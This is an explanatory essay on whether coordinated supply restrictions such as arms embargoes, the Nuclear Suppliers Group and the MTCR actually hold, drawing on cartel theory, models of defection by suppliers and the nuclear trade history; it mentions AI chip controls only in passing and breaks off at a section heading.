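# Do coordinated supply restrictions hold? Supplier groups, arms embargoes and the case of AI

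## What is a coordinated supply restriction, and what would count as its holding?

A coordinated supply restriction is an agreement among several sellers to sell a particular buyer less of something it wants, or none at all. The buyers are governments and armed groups, and the goods have included rifles, uranium enrichment plants, machine tools and computer chips. The target is the government or group the sellers mean to deprive.

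Sellers coordinate because a single seller can rarely stop a buyer from obtaining a good. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment noted in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) that the United States was the sole producer of very few technologies useful to weapons programmes, so its controls depended on what other potential suppliers did. Artificial intelligence has since become a contested good, and Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* how the Biden administration made advanced computing, including AI, one of its technology policy priorities.

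Sellers that agree to refuse or limit the same sales form a supplier group. They are usually states, which carry out the agreement by denying export licences to their own companies. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), for example, 48 governments follow common guidelines for exports of nuclear equipment and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members of a supplier group give up revenue to keep goods from a target. Members of a price cartel also sell less than they could, but they do so to raise the price. When OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, sets production quotas, its members will still sell to more or less anyone who pays the higher price.

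An arms embargo is a ban on supplying weapons to a named target, imposed by the UN Security Council, a regional body or a single state. In July 2018, for example, the Security Council barred all UN members from supplying arms to South Sudan, directly or indirectly (Bove and Böhmelt, 2021, *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*). Embargoes vary in legal reach. Security Council embargoes oblige every UN member to stop such sales, while the European Union's ban on arms exports to Russia has no such global reach (Vorrath, 2024, *UN Arms Embargoes under Scrutiny*).

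An export control regime is an informal agreement among states on which goods need an export licence and how governments decide on licences. For example, partners in the Missile Technology Control Regime apply a strong presumption against exporting rockets and drones that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres, but the regime is not legally binding and has no system for verifying compliance. The term overlaps with "supplier group", since the Nuclear Suppliers Group is a supplier group whose members work through an export control regime.

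"Sanctions" is the widest term. It covers arms embargoes, travel bans, asset freezes and, at the extreme, bans on nearly all trade, such as the one the Security Council imposed on Iraq in 1990. Only some sanctions restrict supply; a travel ban on a general, for example, does not stop his army from getting weapons.

### The main bodies and when they began

- **1949 to 1994: CoCom**, the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies, 17 states by the end, used it to keep militarily useful technology from communist countries.
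- **From 1966: mandatory UN arms embargoes.** The Security Council imposes them, and all UN members must comply. The first two targets were Southern Rhodesia and South Africa.
- **1975: the Nuclear Suppliers Group.** Its members, now 48 governments, founded it after a nuclear explosion, India's test of 1974, to keep civilian nuclear trade from feeding weapons programmes.
- **1987: the MTCR.** The G7 countries founded it, and its 35 partners try to limit the spread of missiles and drones able to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
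- **1996: the Wassenaar Arrangement.** It began with 33 states and has 42, which control exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods to prevent destabilising build-ups.

Wassenaar replaced CoCom but had a different aim. CoCom's members had an agreed adversary, so one can ask whether it kept a given machine from the Soviet Union. The Wassenaar Arrangement is by its own description not directed against any state or group of states, Russia was among its founders, and each member government decides for itself which sales to refuse. The equivalent question has no single answer for Wassenaar because its members have no agreed list of countries to deny. Its membership also has gaps, since China, a major producer of both arms and electronics, belongs to neither Wassenaar nor the MTCR.

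All of these instruments except CoCom are still in use. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a 2026 yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that 14 UN and 22 EU arms embargoes were in force during 2025. The chapter describes the whole set of controls as under significant strain, with states increasingly acting alone or through other forums, but finds no serious attempt to dismantle it.

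### Five tests of holding

People who disagree about whether such restrictions work are often applying different tests. LeBrun (2017), in *Do UN arms embargoes 'work'?*, observed that embargoes are bound to look like failures if success means that no new weapons get through, but look better if success is judged by the target's costs or the conduct of violators named by UN investigators. Brzoska (2009), in *A quantitative analysis of arms embargoes*, distinguished three levels of effectiveness: a change in the target's policy, a change in the flow of arms, and the satisfaction of the governments that imposed the embargo. The third measures the opinion of those governments, which may be content to have signalled disapproval. To judge whether a restriction holds, it helps to set that level aside and split the other two into five tests.

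One question is whether every capable seller refuses. A sale may come from a member that breaks the agreement, which is defection, or from an outside supplier, a capable seller that never joined. Whether a sale counts as defection can itself be disputed. In the early 1990s Russia, which had promised to follow the MTCR's rules without being a member, planned to sell India rocket motors and the technology to make them. Russia and India argued that the motors suited only space launchers. The United States argued that the rules forbade such a transfer to a country with a military missile programme. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Russia agreed in July 1993 to withhold further production technology, but it had already shipped much of the documentation, and the sale of four motors was to go ahead.

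A second test is whether deliveries to the target fall. Fruchart, Holtom and Wezeman, with colleagues at Uppsala University, applied this test and one other to 27 embargoes in *United Nations Arms Embargoes* (2007). A fall in imports may matter little if the target has large weapons stockpiles or its own arms factories. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia had both, and under embargo it met its own needs and had weapons left over to supply to other embargoed parties.

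Whether the target lacks the capability is therefore a separate question, and the answer depends on how broadly one defines the capability. The Office of Technology Assessment cited the blocking of Argentina's Condor missile technology, which Iraq had wanted for its Badr 2000 missile, as a frequently mentioned success. It also noted that the countries then suspected of seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons had combat aircraft that could deliver them. Missile controls could keep long-range, accurate missiles from such a country, but it would still have a means of delivery.

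The fourth test, whether the target pays more or waits longer, is the one on which the Office of Technology Assessment rested its case. Its analysts wrote that export controls cannot completely block the spread of weapons of mass destruction. What controls can do is raise the cost and difficulty of a weapons programme, and so buy time for diplomacy and other measures. The analysts listed the ways in which even leaky controls hurt a buyer:

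- It has to find an unscrupulous seller.
- It may need larger quantities than such a seller can provide.
- It may get the machine without the spare parts and technical help to keep it running.
- It may have to fall back on a costlier way of making the weapon.
- Any one illicit purchase, if discovered, can expose the whole programme.

How much this achieves depends, in their account, on the weapon, the target's industrial development, the availability of the goods, and how well exporting countries cooperate and enforce their rules. They gave controls the best chance against nuclear weapons, because the material for a bomb is difficult and costly to produce, and little chance against biological ones, because food and drug companies everywhere use the same basic equipment. Gallagher and colleagues came to a similar view of the later record, finding that agreements to deny technology had slowed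 determined buyers but rarely stopped them. They added that denial had also spurred home production, in which the target makes for itself what it can no longer buy, a drawback that sellers tend to overlook.

The last test is whether the target changes its behaviour. Fruchart and colleagues judged this by different evidence for different embargoes, such as political statements, violence against civilians, or progress in carrying out a peace agreement. This test is the most demanding and the least tied to supply. The researchers counted two cases, North Korea in 1993 and Eritrea and Ethiopia in 2005, in which the target improved its conduct under threat of an embargo that the Security Council never imposed. Jadoon and Early (2024), in *Embargoes, weapons, and violence*, theorise that an embargo that succeeds in restricting supply could even make behaviour worse, because a government whose army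 it has weakened may turn to repressing civilians instead.

An invented case shows how the results can differ. Suppose that six countries make military thermal cameras, which let soldiers see at night, and that a government at war buys 1,000 of them a year at $10,000 each. Five of the six agree to stop selling to it, and all five keep their word. The sixth, which never joined the agreement, sells the government 300 cameras a year at $25,000 each. A trader in a neighbouring country lawfully buys another 100 from one of the five and resells them to the government at that price. This is called diversion, which means passing on lawfully sold goods to a target that could not have bought them itself.

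| Test | What happens in the invented case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every capable seller refuses | Five refuse, the sixth sells | Fails |
| Deliveries fall | From 1,000 cameras a year to 400 | Passes |
| The target lacks the capability | Its best units still fight at night | Fails |
| The target pays more or waits longer | $25,000 a camera instead of $10,000; 14 months' wait instead of three | Passes |
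| The target changes its behaviour | The war goes on | Fails |

The five failed if they wanted to end night fighting, but they may have succeeded if they wanted to delay an offensive until peace talks could start. Brzoska (2008), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Arms Embargoes*, found a similar pattern in 74 real cases, with embargoes affecting targets' imports more often than their behavior.

### Why the results are hard to measure

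An outside observer of the invented case would have trouble filling in even the second row of the table. Trade statistics would record the 100 diverted cameras as the neighbour's imports and show only 300 reaching the target, a fall of 70 percent when the true fall was 60 percent. The recorded value of sales would fall by only a quarter, from $10 million to $7.5 million, although the government's actual spending would not have changed.

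Actual arms flows are hard to observe. Vorrath reports that only a minority of countries tell the UN how they implement embargoes, and those that do follow no common standard. Fruchart and colleagues found very little public data on transfers to non-governmental forces, especially of small arms and ammunition. Researchers have therefore had to look for indirect signs. Bove and Böhmelt used data from 1960 to 2018 to compare neighbours of embargoed states in conflict with neighbours of states in conflict but not under embargo. Recorded imports of major weapons into the embargoed states fell, while imports into their neighbours rose. This could be because weapons were diverted across the border, but also because neighbours armed themselves out of fear or exporters looked for replacement customers. Bove and Böhmelt tried to narrow down these explanations, but they could not observe any weapons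 crossing the border.

*Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2009) uses share prices to look for embargo violations, since well-informed investors might know which arms makers are selling illegally. If fighting suddenly worsens in a country under embargo, demand for weapons there rises, and so should the share price of a company that is secretly supplying it. A law-abiding company gains nothing from the extra demand and loses a little, because the embargo will now last longer. The study tracked 153 companies around 18 events in eight conflicts. Over three days, events that worsened the fighting went with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in abnormal returns for companies based in low-corruption countries, and a rise of over 1 percent for those in high-corruption countries. This suggests that some companies were breaking embargoes, and that the embargoes also reduced sales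 by law-abiding companies. However, the result is an average, it depends on investors knowing who is selling illegally, and it cannot distinguish direct sales from those made through a middleman.

Comparing embargoed countries with all others will also make embargoes look worse than they are, because governments tend to impose them as conflicts worsen. DellaVigna and La Ferrara found that the probability of an embargo was 10 percentage points higher in the year after events that worsened a conflict, so embargoes tend to arrive just as demand for weapons is rising. Many of those still in force concern long, deadlocked wars, and Vorrath notes that critics often take the deadlock as proof that the embargo is useless. Some selection has the opposite effect, because targets with a powerful enough ally may never enter the sample. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto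 an embargo, and in 7 of the 21 cases of a threatened embargo that Fruchart and colleagues examined, at least one permanent member publicly opposed it.

The remaining difficulty is that nobody observes what the target would have bought without the restriction. Comparing purchases before and after is a poor substitute, since the earlier level may be unusual. Deliveries of major weapons to Eritrea, Ethiopia and Sudan, for example, rose significantly while an embargo was only a threat, under contracts signed earlier. A later drop might just mean that those orders were complete. Demena and van Bergeijk (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, pooled 37 studies of sanctions more broadly and traced much of the disagreement among them to the data and control variables the researchers used.

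The Office of Technology Assessment preferred to judge controls by the cost and delay they impose, but thought these were probably impossible to quantify. It conjectured that without controls South Africa might have built dozens of nuclear weapons rather than six, and Iraq might have had a bomb before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. It also thought it logical to assume that controls deterred some governments from trying at all. That assumption is plausible, but it concerns the cases that leave the least evidence. UN investigators can document a smuggled shipment, but they may find no trace of a government that considered the likely cost and dropped the idea.

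## Why can one willing seller undo everyone else's refusal?

Most economic theory about agreements among sellers concerns price cartels. Supplier groups share a weakness with cartels, in that each member would do better by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. Stigler (1964) treated this as a problem of information in *A Theory of Oligopoly*. He argued that members have to enforce any agreement that one of them could profitably break, and that to do so they must first find out who is cheating.

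A firm that secretly cuts its price has to tell its customers, and any of them may tell a rival. If the chance that a rival hears of any one price cut is q, the chance that it hears of at least one of n cuts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.01, a firm that offers a discount to 100 customers has a 63 percent chance of being found out, and one that offers it to 1,000 is almost certain to be. Stigler concluded that cartels can maintain their price for many small buyers even while members secretly undercut each other for the large ones.

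Often the only sign that a rival is cheating is that it wins customers it would not normally win. Customers also move for ordinary reasons, so a firm that loses some cannot be sure why. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the firm to a gambler who suspects a loaded die. A gambler who expects to lose 30% of rounds could lose 20 out of 50 through bad luck, but not 400 out of 1,000.

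Stigler thought cartels would do especially well against governments, because a government that opens sealed bids in public reveals every seller's price. But a government under a supply restriction is a single large buyer with every reason to hide its purchases, so by Stigler's reasoning sales to it are about the hardest to police.

### When it pays to keep a price agreement

Catching a cheat deters others only if the cheat then loses something. In a price cartel, the cheat loses its share of future cartel profits. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) gives the standard condition for this loss to be enough to deter cheating.

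Suppose that n identical firms sell the same good and split the monopoly profit Π equally, so that each earns Π/n per period. A firm that undercuts the others very slightly takes the whole market and earns almost all of Π for one period. The others then notice, the agreement collapses, and competition drives everyone's profit to zero. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. Keeping the agreement is then worth

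Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / (n(1 − δ)),

while cheating is worth Π. Keeping it pays if Π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π. Dividing both sides by Π and rearranging gives

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Number of firms | Lowest discount factor at which the cartel lasts | Equivalent interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 11% |

As a cartel adds firms, each firm's share of future profits shrinks, but the gain from cheating stays the same. Ten firms therefore have to be much more patient than two. Slow detection also makes a cartel harder to sustain, because the relevant discount factor covers the time the others take to notice and respond. If the yearly discount factor is 0.9, a cartel of ten can survive as long as its members catch a cheat within a year. If they need two years, the relevant factor is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the largest cartel that can last has five members.

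### How long real cartels last

Many cartels last longer than Stigler's emphasis on cheating would suggest. In the large-sample studies that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed, average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, while many others lasted five to ten years. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a fumigant, lasted only from January to November 1990 because one major producer refused to help raise prices. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown.

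The survey also looked at why 50 cartel episodes ended, in 19 industries that scholars had studied in depth. The most common cause was the entry of new producers, which ended just over a third of the episodes. Disputes over how to share the market ended about a quarter, and cheating ended three of the 50. Studies of larger samples attribute more of the breakdowns to members' conduct. In those studies, "cheating and disagreement" accounted for between 24 and 59 percent of breakdowns, but that category combines secret cheating with open quarrels.

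The case studies suggest that outside suppliers may be a greater threat to a supplier group than defection, but these studies are an imperfect guide. Levenstein and Suslow left out state-run cartels such as OPEC because governments have aims besides profit and other means of enforcement, yet the members of supplier groups are usually governments. Many of the samples also consist of cartels that prosecutors caught. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most published estimates of the share of cartels that authorities uncover fall between 10 and 33 percent. Nobody knows whether the rest last longer or break up for different reasons.

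The cartels that lasted tended to put effort into monitoring one another and settling differences cheaply. Members of the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s exchanged monthly sales figures, and any company that had exceeded its quota by the end of the year had to buy citric acid from a member that had fallen short. A later statistical study, *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, found that cartels with this kind of compensation scheme were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to.

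### Why denial is harder than a high price

The threat of collapse helps hold a price cartel together because its members would lose the extra profit it earns them. Members of a supplier group cannot rely on that threat, because if the group collapses they get their old customer back. They may regret the collapse for security reasons, but they benefit commercially. Refusing to sell also brings in no money with which the group could compensate the members that give up the most.

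Outside suppliers are also a bigger problem for a group trying to deny a product to a target than for a cartel trying to raise prices. A cartel that controls most of a market can still charge more than the competitive price while a small outsider sells beside it. The cartel can also invite the outsider to join, or try to drive it out. Levenstein and Suslow describe a study of 47 attempts to enter markets run by shipping cartels. Some cartels made room for the newcomer, while others started a price war, typically halving fares on the newcomer's routes for about three months. A supplier group cannot undercut an outside supplier this way, because it would have to sell to the target.

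Above all, a group that wants to deny a capability needs every capable seller to refuse. Suppose that each seller refuses with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all of them refuse is 0.95ⁿ:

- With five sellers, it is 0.77.
- With 20 sellers, it is 0.36.

Stigler's arithmetic applies here too, but it works against the group. He combined small chances that each rival would hear of a discount, and found that at least one almost certainly would. Here, each seller has a small chance of agreeing to sell. For a 90 percent chance that everyone refuses, each member of a group of five must refuse with probability 0.98, and each member of a group of 20 with probability 0.995. The restriction must also last. If each of five sellers has a 0.95 probability of holding out each year, the chance that all five are still refusing after three years is only 0.46.

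Sellers do not decide independently, which can strengthen or weaken a restriction. If they all follow the same ally's lead, the chance that all refuse could be close to 0.95, however many there are. But if one sells, that may persuade the others to sell too.

### One supplier's choice

Let m be the profit a supplier would make on a sale, v the value it places on keeping the good from the target, and s the penalty it expects for selling, such as a fine, lost trade or an ally's anger. Let p be the chance that its own refusal decides the outcome. In the simplest case, p is the chance that every other capable seller refuses, because the target can get the good if any one of them sells.

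Refusing is worth p·v to the supplier, and selling is worth m − s. It refuses if

p·v + s > m.

In the invented thermal camera example, six countries could supply a government at war. Suppose one of them would make $2 million from a sale, expects a penalty worth $500,000 if it sells, and values keeping the cameras from that government at $10 million. Whether it sells depends on what it believes the other five will do.

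| What the supplier expects | p | p·v + s | Profit m | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the other five refuses with probability 0.95 | 0.77 | $8.2 million | $2 million | Refuse |
| Each refuses with probability 0.7 | 0.17 | $2.2 million | $2 million | Refuse, just |
| Each refuses with probability 0.6 | 0.08 | $1.3 million | $2 million | Sell |
| One of them is already selling all the target wants | 0 | $0.5 million | $2 million | Sell |

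The country values denial five times as much as the profit in every row, yet it sells once it loses confidence that the others will refuse. In the last row, v no longer affects the decision, so the country would sell even if it valued denial at $10 billion. Only a penalty of more than $2 million would stop it.

In 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States imposed a grain embargo on the Soviet Union, which one willing seller helped to undo. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, recounts how Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community met eight days after the announcement and pledged not to exploit the embargo. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price, and Argentina dropped out. In April it signed a deal guaranteeing exports for five years. Australia and then Canada increased their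 sales too. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo soon after taking office.

The Soviet offer also shows that m is not fixed. When most sellers refuse, the target will pay more to those that remain, so selling becomes more tempting as the restriction appears to succeed.

Some governments have reasons to refuse that do not depend on p. *Instrumental or Symbolic?* (Walentek 2019) reviews research suggesting that leaders gain support at home by imposing sanctions, whether or not the sanctions achieve anything. Such a gain would work like s and remain after the first open sale. Walentek's own tests gave more support to another explanation, that governments cooperate to make sanctions effective. States were more likely to sanction together if they had spent years in the same international organisation and had a record of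 observing earlier sanctions.

That finding fits a model in which states meet repeatedly and can respond to one another's past behaviour. If two states each bear a cost c to give the other a benefit b, cooperation can last when the probability of another encounter is at least c/b. With a cost of $2 million and a benefit of $10 million, a probability of 0.2 is enough. Cooperation is easier to sustain in the model than in the camera case, because each state's contribution in the model does some good whatever third parties do.

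### What the target loses

In the original version of the camera case, five countries kept refusing to sell even though the sixth was selling. Penalties might explain this, but so might the sixth country's limited output. It sold the government only 300 cameras a year, so each of the other refusals still reduced the total number the government could buy. A willing seller fully undoes the restriction only if it can supply enough of an equally good product at the old price.

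Suppose that the best product on the market is worth V₁ to the target and costs P₁, while the best one it can still buy is worth V₂ and costs P₂. The restriction costs the target

(V₁ − P₁) − (V₂ − P₂) = (V₁ − V₂) + (P₂ − P₁),

which is the gap in quality plus the extra price. Take a machine tool that is worth $30 million to the target over its lifetime and costs $5 million. Nineteen of the world's 20 makers refuse to sell. The last one makes a slightly worse machine, worth $26 million, and charges $7 million. The target loses $4 million in quality and $2 million in price, or $6 million in total. Had all 20 refused, and had the target been unable to make a substitute itself, it would have lost the full $25 million.

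In this formula, the loss depends on how good the best remaining seller is, not on how many makers refuse. Recruiting another maker of mediocre machines achieves little while a maker of better ones is still selling. But two or three firms could cause a large loss by themselves if nobody else made anything close to their product. For standardised goods like grain, the quality gap is zero, so only the price can change. According to work in trade theory that Drezner cites, a sender must control more than half of the capacity to produce such a good before it can affect the target's terms of trade.

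A sole willing seller may be able to charge a great deal. In the example, it could push its price towards $26 million, leaving the target hardly better off than without the machine. The restriction would then cost the target almost as much as complete denial, but the target would have the machine. A leaky restriction can therefore pass the test of cost while failing the test of capability. If a second maker of similar machines starts selling, competition will bring the price down, so a second leak can matter even after the first has ended denial. Eliza Gheorghe's market theory of nuclear proliferation depends on this kind of competition among suppliers.

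### Do larger coalitions help?

For years, the data suggested that sanctions by many states worked no better than sanctions by one, even though each additional refusal should close off one of the target's alternatives. Drezner counted at least four studies in which successful sanctions had the least cooperation among the states imposing them, and none that found a significant positive link between cooperation and success. These studies measured whether the target made concessions, not whether it failed to obtain a good, and they covered aid cuts and import bans as well as refusals to sell.

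Drezner's explanation was that coalitions fall apart. In his 110 cases from between 1914 and 1990, more cooperation went with significantly smaller concessions than a single state obtained alone, unless an international organisation backed the coalition, in which case it went with larger ones. He concluded that a smaller sanctions effort that holds is better policy than a larger one that is likely to break.

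By Drezner's figures, sanctions with no cooperation cost the target about 1 percent of its national income on average. Those with significant cooperation cost it 3.3 percent if no organisation backed them and 3.7 percent if one did. Coalitions without an organisation therefore did nearly as much economic damage as those with one. Drezner infers that their targets held out because they expected the coalition to break up, as the grain exporters' coalition had.

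The evidence that institutions help coalitions is limited, since only ten of the 110 cases involved significant cooperation. Drezner's coefficients also imply that a broad coalition with institutional backing does only modestly better than a state acting alone. Its advantage is about a quarter the size of the disadvantage that a broad coalition has without that backing. On these estimates, institutions mostly keep a broad coalition from doing worse than a single state would.

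There are other explanations for the old pattern. States may form coalitions only over grave threats, where targets are least willing to give way. Drezner looked for signs of this in his data, such as more cooperation in territorial disputes, and did not find them. Miers and Morgan, whose 2002 study Walentek summarises, thought that a coalition with one demand should do better than a single state, but that a coalition with several demands needs an institution to hold it to a common position.

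Newer data have produced different results. Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, used a collection of 888 threatened or imposed sanctions, several times larger than the older one. According to Walentek, they found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often on average, especially over security issues, and that the results fitted Miers and Morgan's theory, although few of the cases combined several senders with several demands. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, tested 18 factors that scholars had proposed by running a regression with every possible combination of them, 262,143 in all. The involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target were the two factors robustly associated with success, both for threats and for sanctions in force.

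The dispute over size is unsettled, but both the older and newer data indicate that institutions help. The supplier's calculation suggests how they might do so. Regular meetings reassure each member that the others are still refusing, which raises its estimate of p. Breaking a formal commitment damages an organisation that members value for other reasons, which raises s. An organisation can also channel payments to the members losing the most, which offsets m. Drezner gives the example of payments to Jordan and Turkey, which bordered Iraq and stood to lose trade when the UN imposed sanctions on it.

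The size of the institution may matter too. Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (2014) describes a theory, developed with Robert Spice, that small organisations such as the European Union should be far better than the UN at securing members' cooperation. That would fit with fewer members having to refuse, but a smaller organisation also leaves out more sellers who could supply the goods.

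A powerful state can also help bring about joint restrictions. Lisa Martin's 1992 study of 99 sanctions cases, as Walentek recounts it, distinguished three ways states come to impose sanctions together. Their interests may coincide, each may impose sanctions on condition that the others do, or a leading state may force them. Martin found that international organisations played a crucial part and that cooperation was greater when sanctions were costly. In a theoretical model by Stone, Slantchev and London, a large leading state forms a narrow coalition whose members each contribute a lot.

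Coercion works on sellers directly, so it can restrain even those that do not care about denial. In 1996 the United States passed a law penalising foreign companies that invested in the energy industries of Iran and Libya. Japan and the European Union protested, but Drezner judges that the law helped keep significant foreign capital out of Iran. The law did not change Iran's foreign policy.

Penalties deter defection only if the threat is believable. Drezner points out that a coalition has every incentive to threaten punishment beforehand, but less reason to carry it out once a member has defected. Punishing an ally reduces trade and damages goodwill, and it does not recover the goods already sold. He concludes that coalitions can keep wavering states from defecting only by offering them inducements. This makes denial more expensive for the states that most want it, since they must compensate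 others for lost sales as well as give up their own.

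## Did the Nuclear Suppliers Group keep bomb-making technology out of reach?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has the best claim of any supplier group to have kept a capability from governments that wanted it. It also had to withhold less than most. A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 from under 1 percent in natural uranium to about 90 percent in the material usually used for weapons. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Without either process, a country can generate electricity from reactors but cannot make the core of a bomb. Suppliers could therefore refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants and still sell reactors.

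### India's purchases and the test of 1974

In the 1950s suppliers did not coordinate such refusals. Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) uses diplomatic archives to trace how Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy commission, played suppliers off against one another. France signed a cooperation agreement with India in 1951 and proposed a reactor. Indian officials let it be known that two other, unnamed governments were expected to take part. Britain, worried about coming third behind France and the United States, transferred the design of a research reactor to India in 1955. The British reactor used better fuel than the French model and left India with more control.

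Canada and the United States supplied a more powerful reactor, CIRUS, in a deal completed in 1956. While the United States was arranging a further sale, Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow, and Indian officials later told the Americans what the Soviet Union could offer. Each superpower wanted the business partly because it feared the other would do too little to keep India from building a bomb. American firms later built India's first nuclear power stations and helped with its first reprocessing plant, which produced plutonium in 1964.

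In May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. It had produced the plutonium in a Canadian-supplied reactor and separated it using reprocessing technology of American origin.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, had not prevented this. India had refused to sign it and accepted only bilateral arrangements with its suppliers. Under the treaty's Article III.2, parties may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make or use it, to a country without nuclear weapons only if the material is under safeguards, the inspections and accounts by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts material to weapons. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), 15 supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to deal with exports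 under this article. But the article covers neither technology, such as the design of a reactor, nor dual-use equipment, as Tropepi (2026) told a UN meeting on behalf of the group's chair.

By the mid-1970s, France hoped to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Iran, Pakistan and South Korea, and Brazil was seeking help with the whole fuel cycle from West Germany and others. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975 to stop suppliers competing for such sales. France and West Germany opposed joining until Washington and Moscow pressured them. Members agreed on guidelines in January 1976 and made them public two years later, when eight governments from both sides of the Cold War sent the IAEA similar letters on the same day. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978) reproduces the letters.

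### What members agreed to refuse

The guidelines start from a "trigger list" of nuclear materials, plants and equipment whose export requires safeguards. Members should sell a listed item only if the buyer's government formally promises not to use it for any nuclear explosive and protects it against theft. The buyer also needs the supplier's consent to pass on the most sensitive items.

Since 1992 members have also asked for full-scope safeguards. Under the text reproduced in IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), a buyer without nuclear weapons must have an agreement with the IAEA covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Under the older practice, a government could import a reactor, let inspectors monitor it, and run another of its own without inspection. The rule has two exceptions. Members may supply what an existing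 plant needs to run safely, and they may carry out contracts signed before April 1992 or, if they joined later, before they joined.

For enrichment and reprocessing the guidelines call for restraint. Gheorghe describes members as having agreed in the 1990s to ban these sales, but the text is looser than that. It allows them if the buyer meets a list of minimum conditions, among them that the buyer:

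- belongs to the NPT and complies with it fully;
- is not the subject of an open IAEA finding that it has seriously breached its safeguards agreement;
- follows the group's guidelines and has reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls of its own;
- promises the supplier non-explosive use and permanent safeguards.

In 2011 members added the condition that the buyer must have an Additional Protocol in force or, until it does, apply suitable safeguards that include a regional system of accounting. The protocol lets IAEA inspectors visit sites where the government has declared no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops. The supplier of an enrichment plant should also seek a binding promise that nobody will use the plant to enrich uranium beyond 20 percent. For established technologies, the supplier should try to deliver the plant as a "black box", which the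 buyer can benefit from but cannot copy.

A separate set of guidelines, agreed in 1992, covers dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. Under its catch-all rule, governments require a licence even for an unlisted product if they learn that it may be going to a nuclear weapons programme. When a member refuses a dual-use sale, it notifies the others, and they are expected to consult it before approving the same sale. The notice gives the refusing member some assurance that the others will also refuse, because it makes taking the order awkward for them. If several members send notices about organisations in one country, members also have grounds for extra restraint in selling that country anything sensitive.

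Members admit newcomers and change the guidelines only by consensus, so each can block a tightening of the rules as well as a loosening. But the guidelines are voluntary, and each government applies them through its own licensing. The guidelines give no member a veto over another's licences, although Gheorghe writes that a single objection stops a transfer. Under the guidelines, a supplier should consult the others about the terms before it starts to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology.

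### Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market

Gheorghe tries to explain why only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons when so many seemed likely to in the 1970s. Her theory divides the actors into buyers, suppliers, and great powers that try to regulate the trade between them.

When suppliers compete, buyers get lower prices, better equipment and, above all, laxer conditions, because a supplier that insists on strict inspections may lose the contract. Even a buyer that talks to only one seller benefits, since the seller knows the buyer could go elsewhere. Gheorghe illustrates the advantage with the number of ways to choose r bidders from n suppliers, n! / (r!(n − r)!). A buyer that wants four bidders can choose them in 210 ways from ten suppliers, but in only five ways from five.

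Great powers can end this competition by organising the suppliers. Gheorghe calls the result a cartel, although its purpose is to deny buyers the technology. In her theory, their success depends on how many great powers there are and how intense their rivalry is. A single dominant power can press suppliers without needing an equal's agreement. Two powers can each police their own allies if they are not trying to undermine each other. Several powers in intense rivalry do worst, because they struggle to agree on rules or on punishments for breaking them.

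To test this, she identified who had supplied each of the world's 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors, and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. She drew on twenty archives, sources in eight languages and dozens of interviews. She then compared this trade with the dates when states acquired the bomb.

| Period | Great powers | Regulation of the market | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
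| 1945 to 1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | Weak | 7 |
| 1975 to 1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | Nuclear Suppliers Group | 2 |
| 1991 to 2014 | One | The same group, with stricter rules | 1 |

The one newcomer after 1990 was North Korea. South Africa gave up its weapons in the same period, which kept the total at nine.

The order of the numbers fits the theory, but there are only ten cases. If each had been equally likely to fall in any of the 70 years, seven or more would still have fallen in the first 30 about 8 percent of the time. Gheorghe also lists only eight states whose programmes the nuclear trade helped, and the list excludes the United States and Britain. Five of the eight acquired the bomb by 1974, and chance alone would produce five or more by then about 22 percent of the time.

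The record of sales is stronger evidence. New transfers of enrichment and reprocessing plants dropped steeply after the group's creation. The few since 1991 that complied with the group's rules went openly to countries that already had the technology. Demand still existed when the drop began. Gheorghe counts twelve states between 1975 and 1980 that wanted nuclear weapons, wanted the ability to build them at short notice, or already had that ability. By 2014 Saudi Arabia was the only state still trying to gain it.

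### South Korea and Romania under pressure

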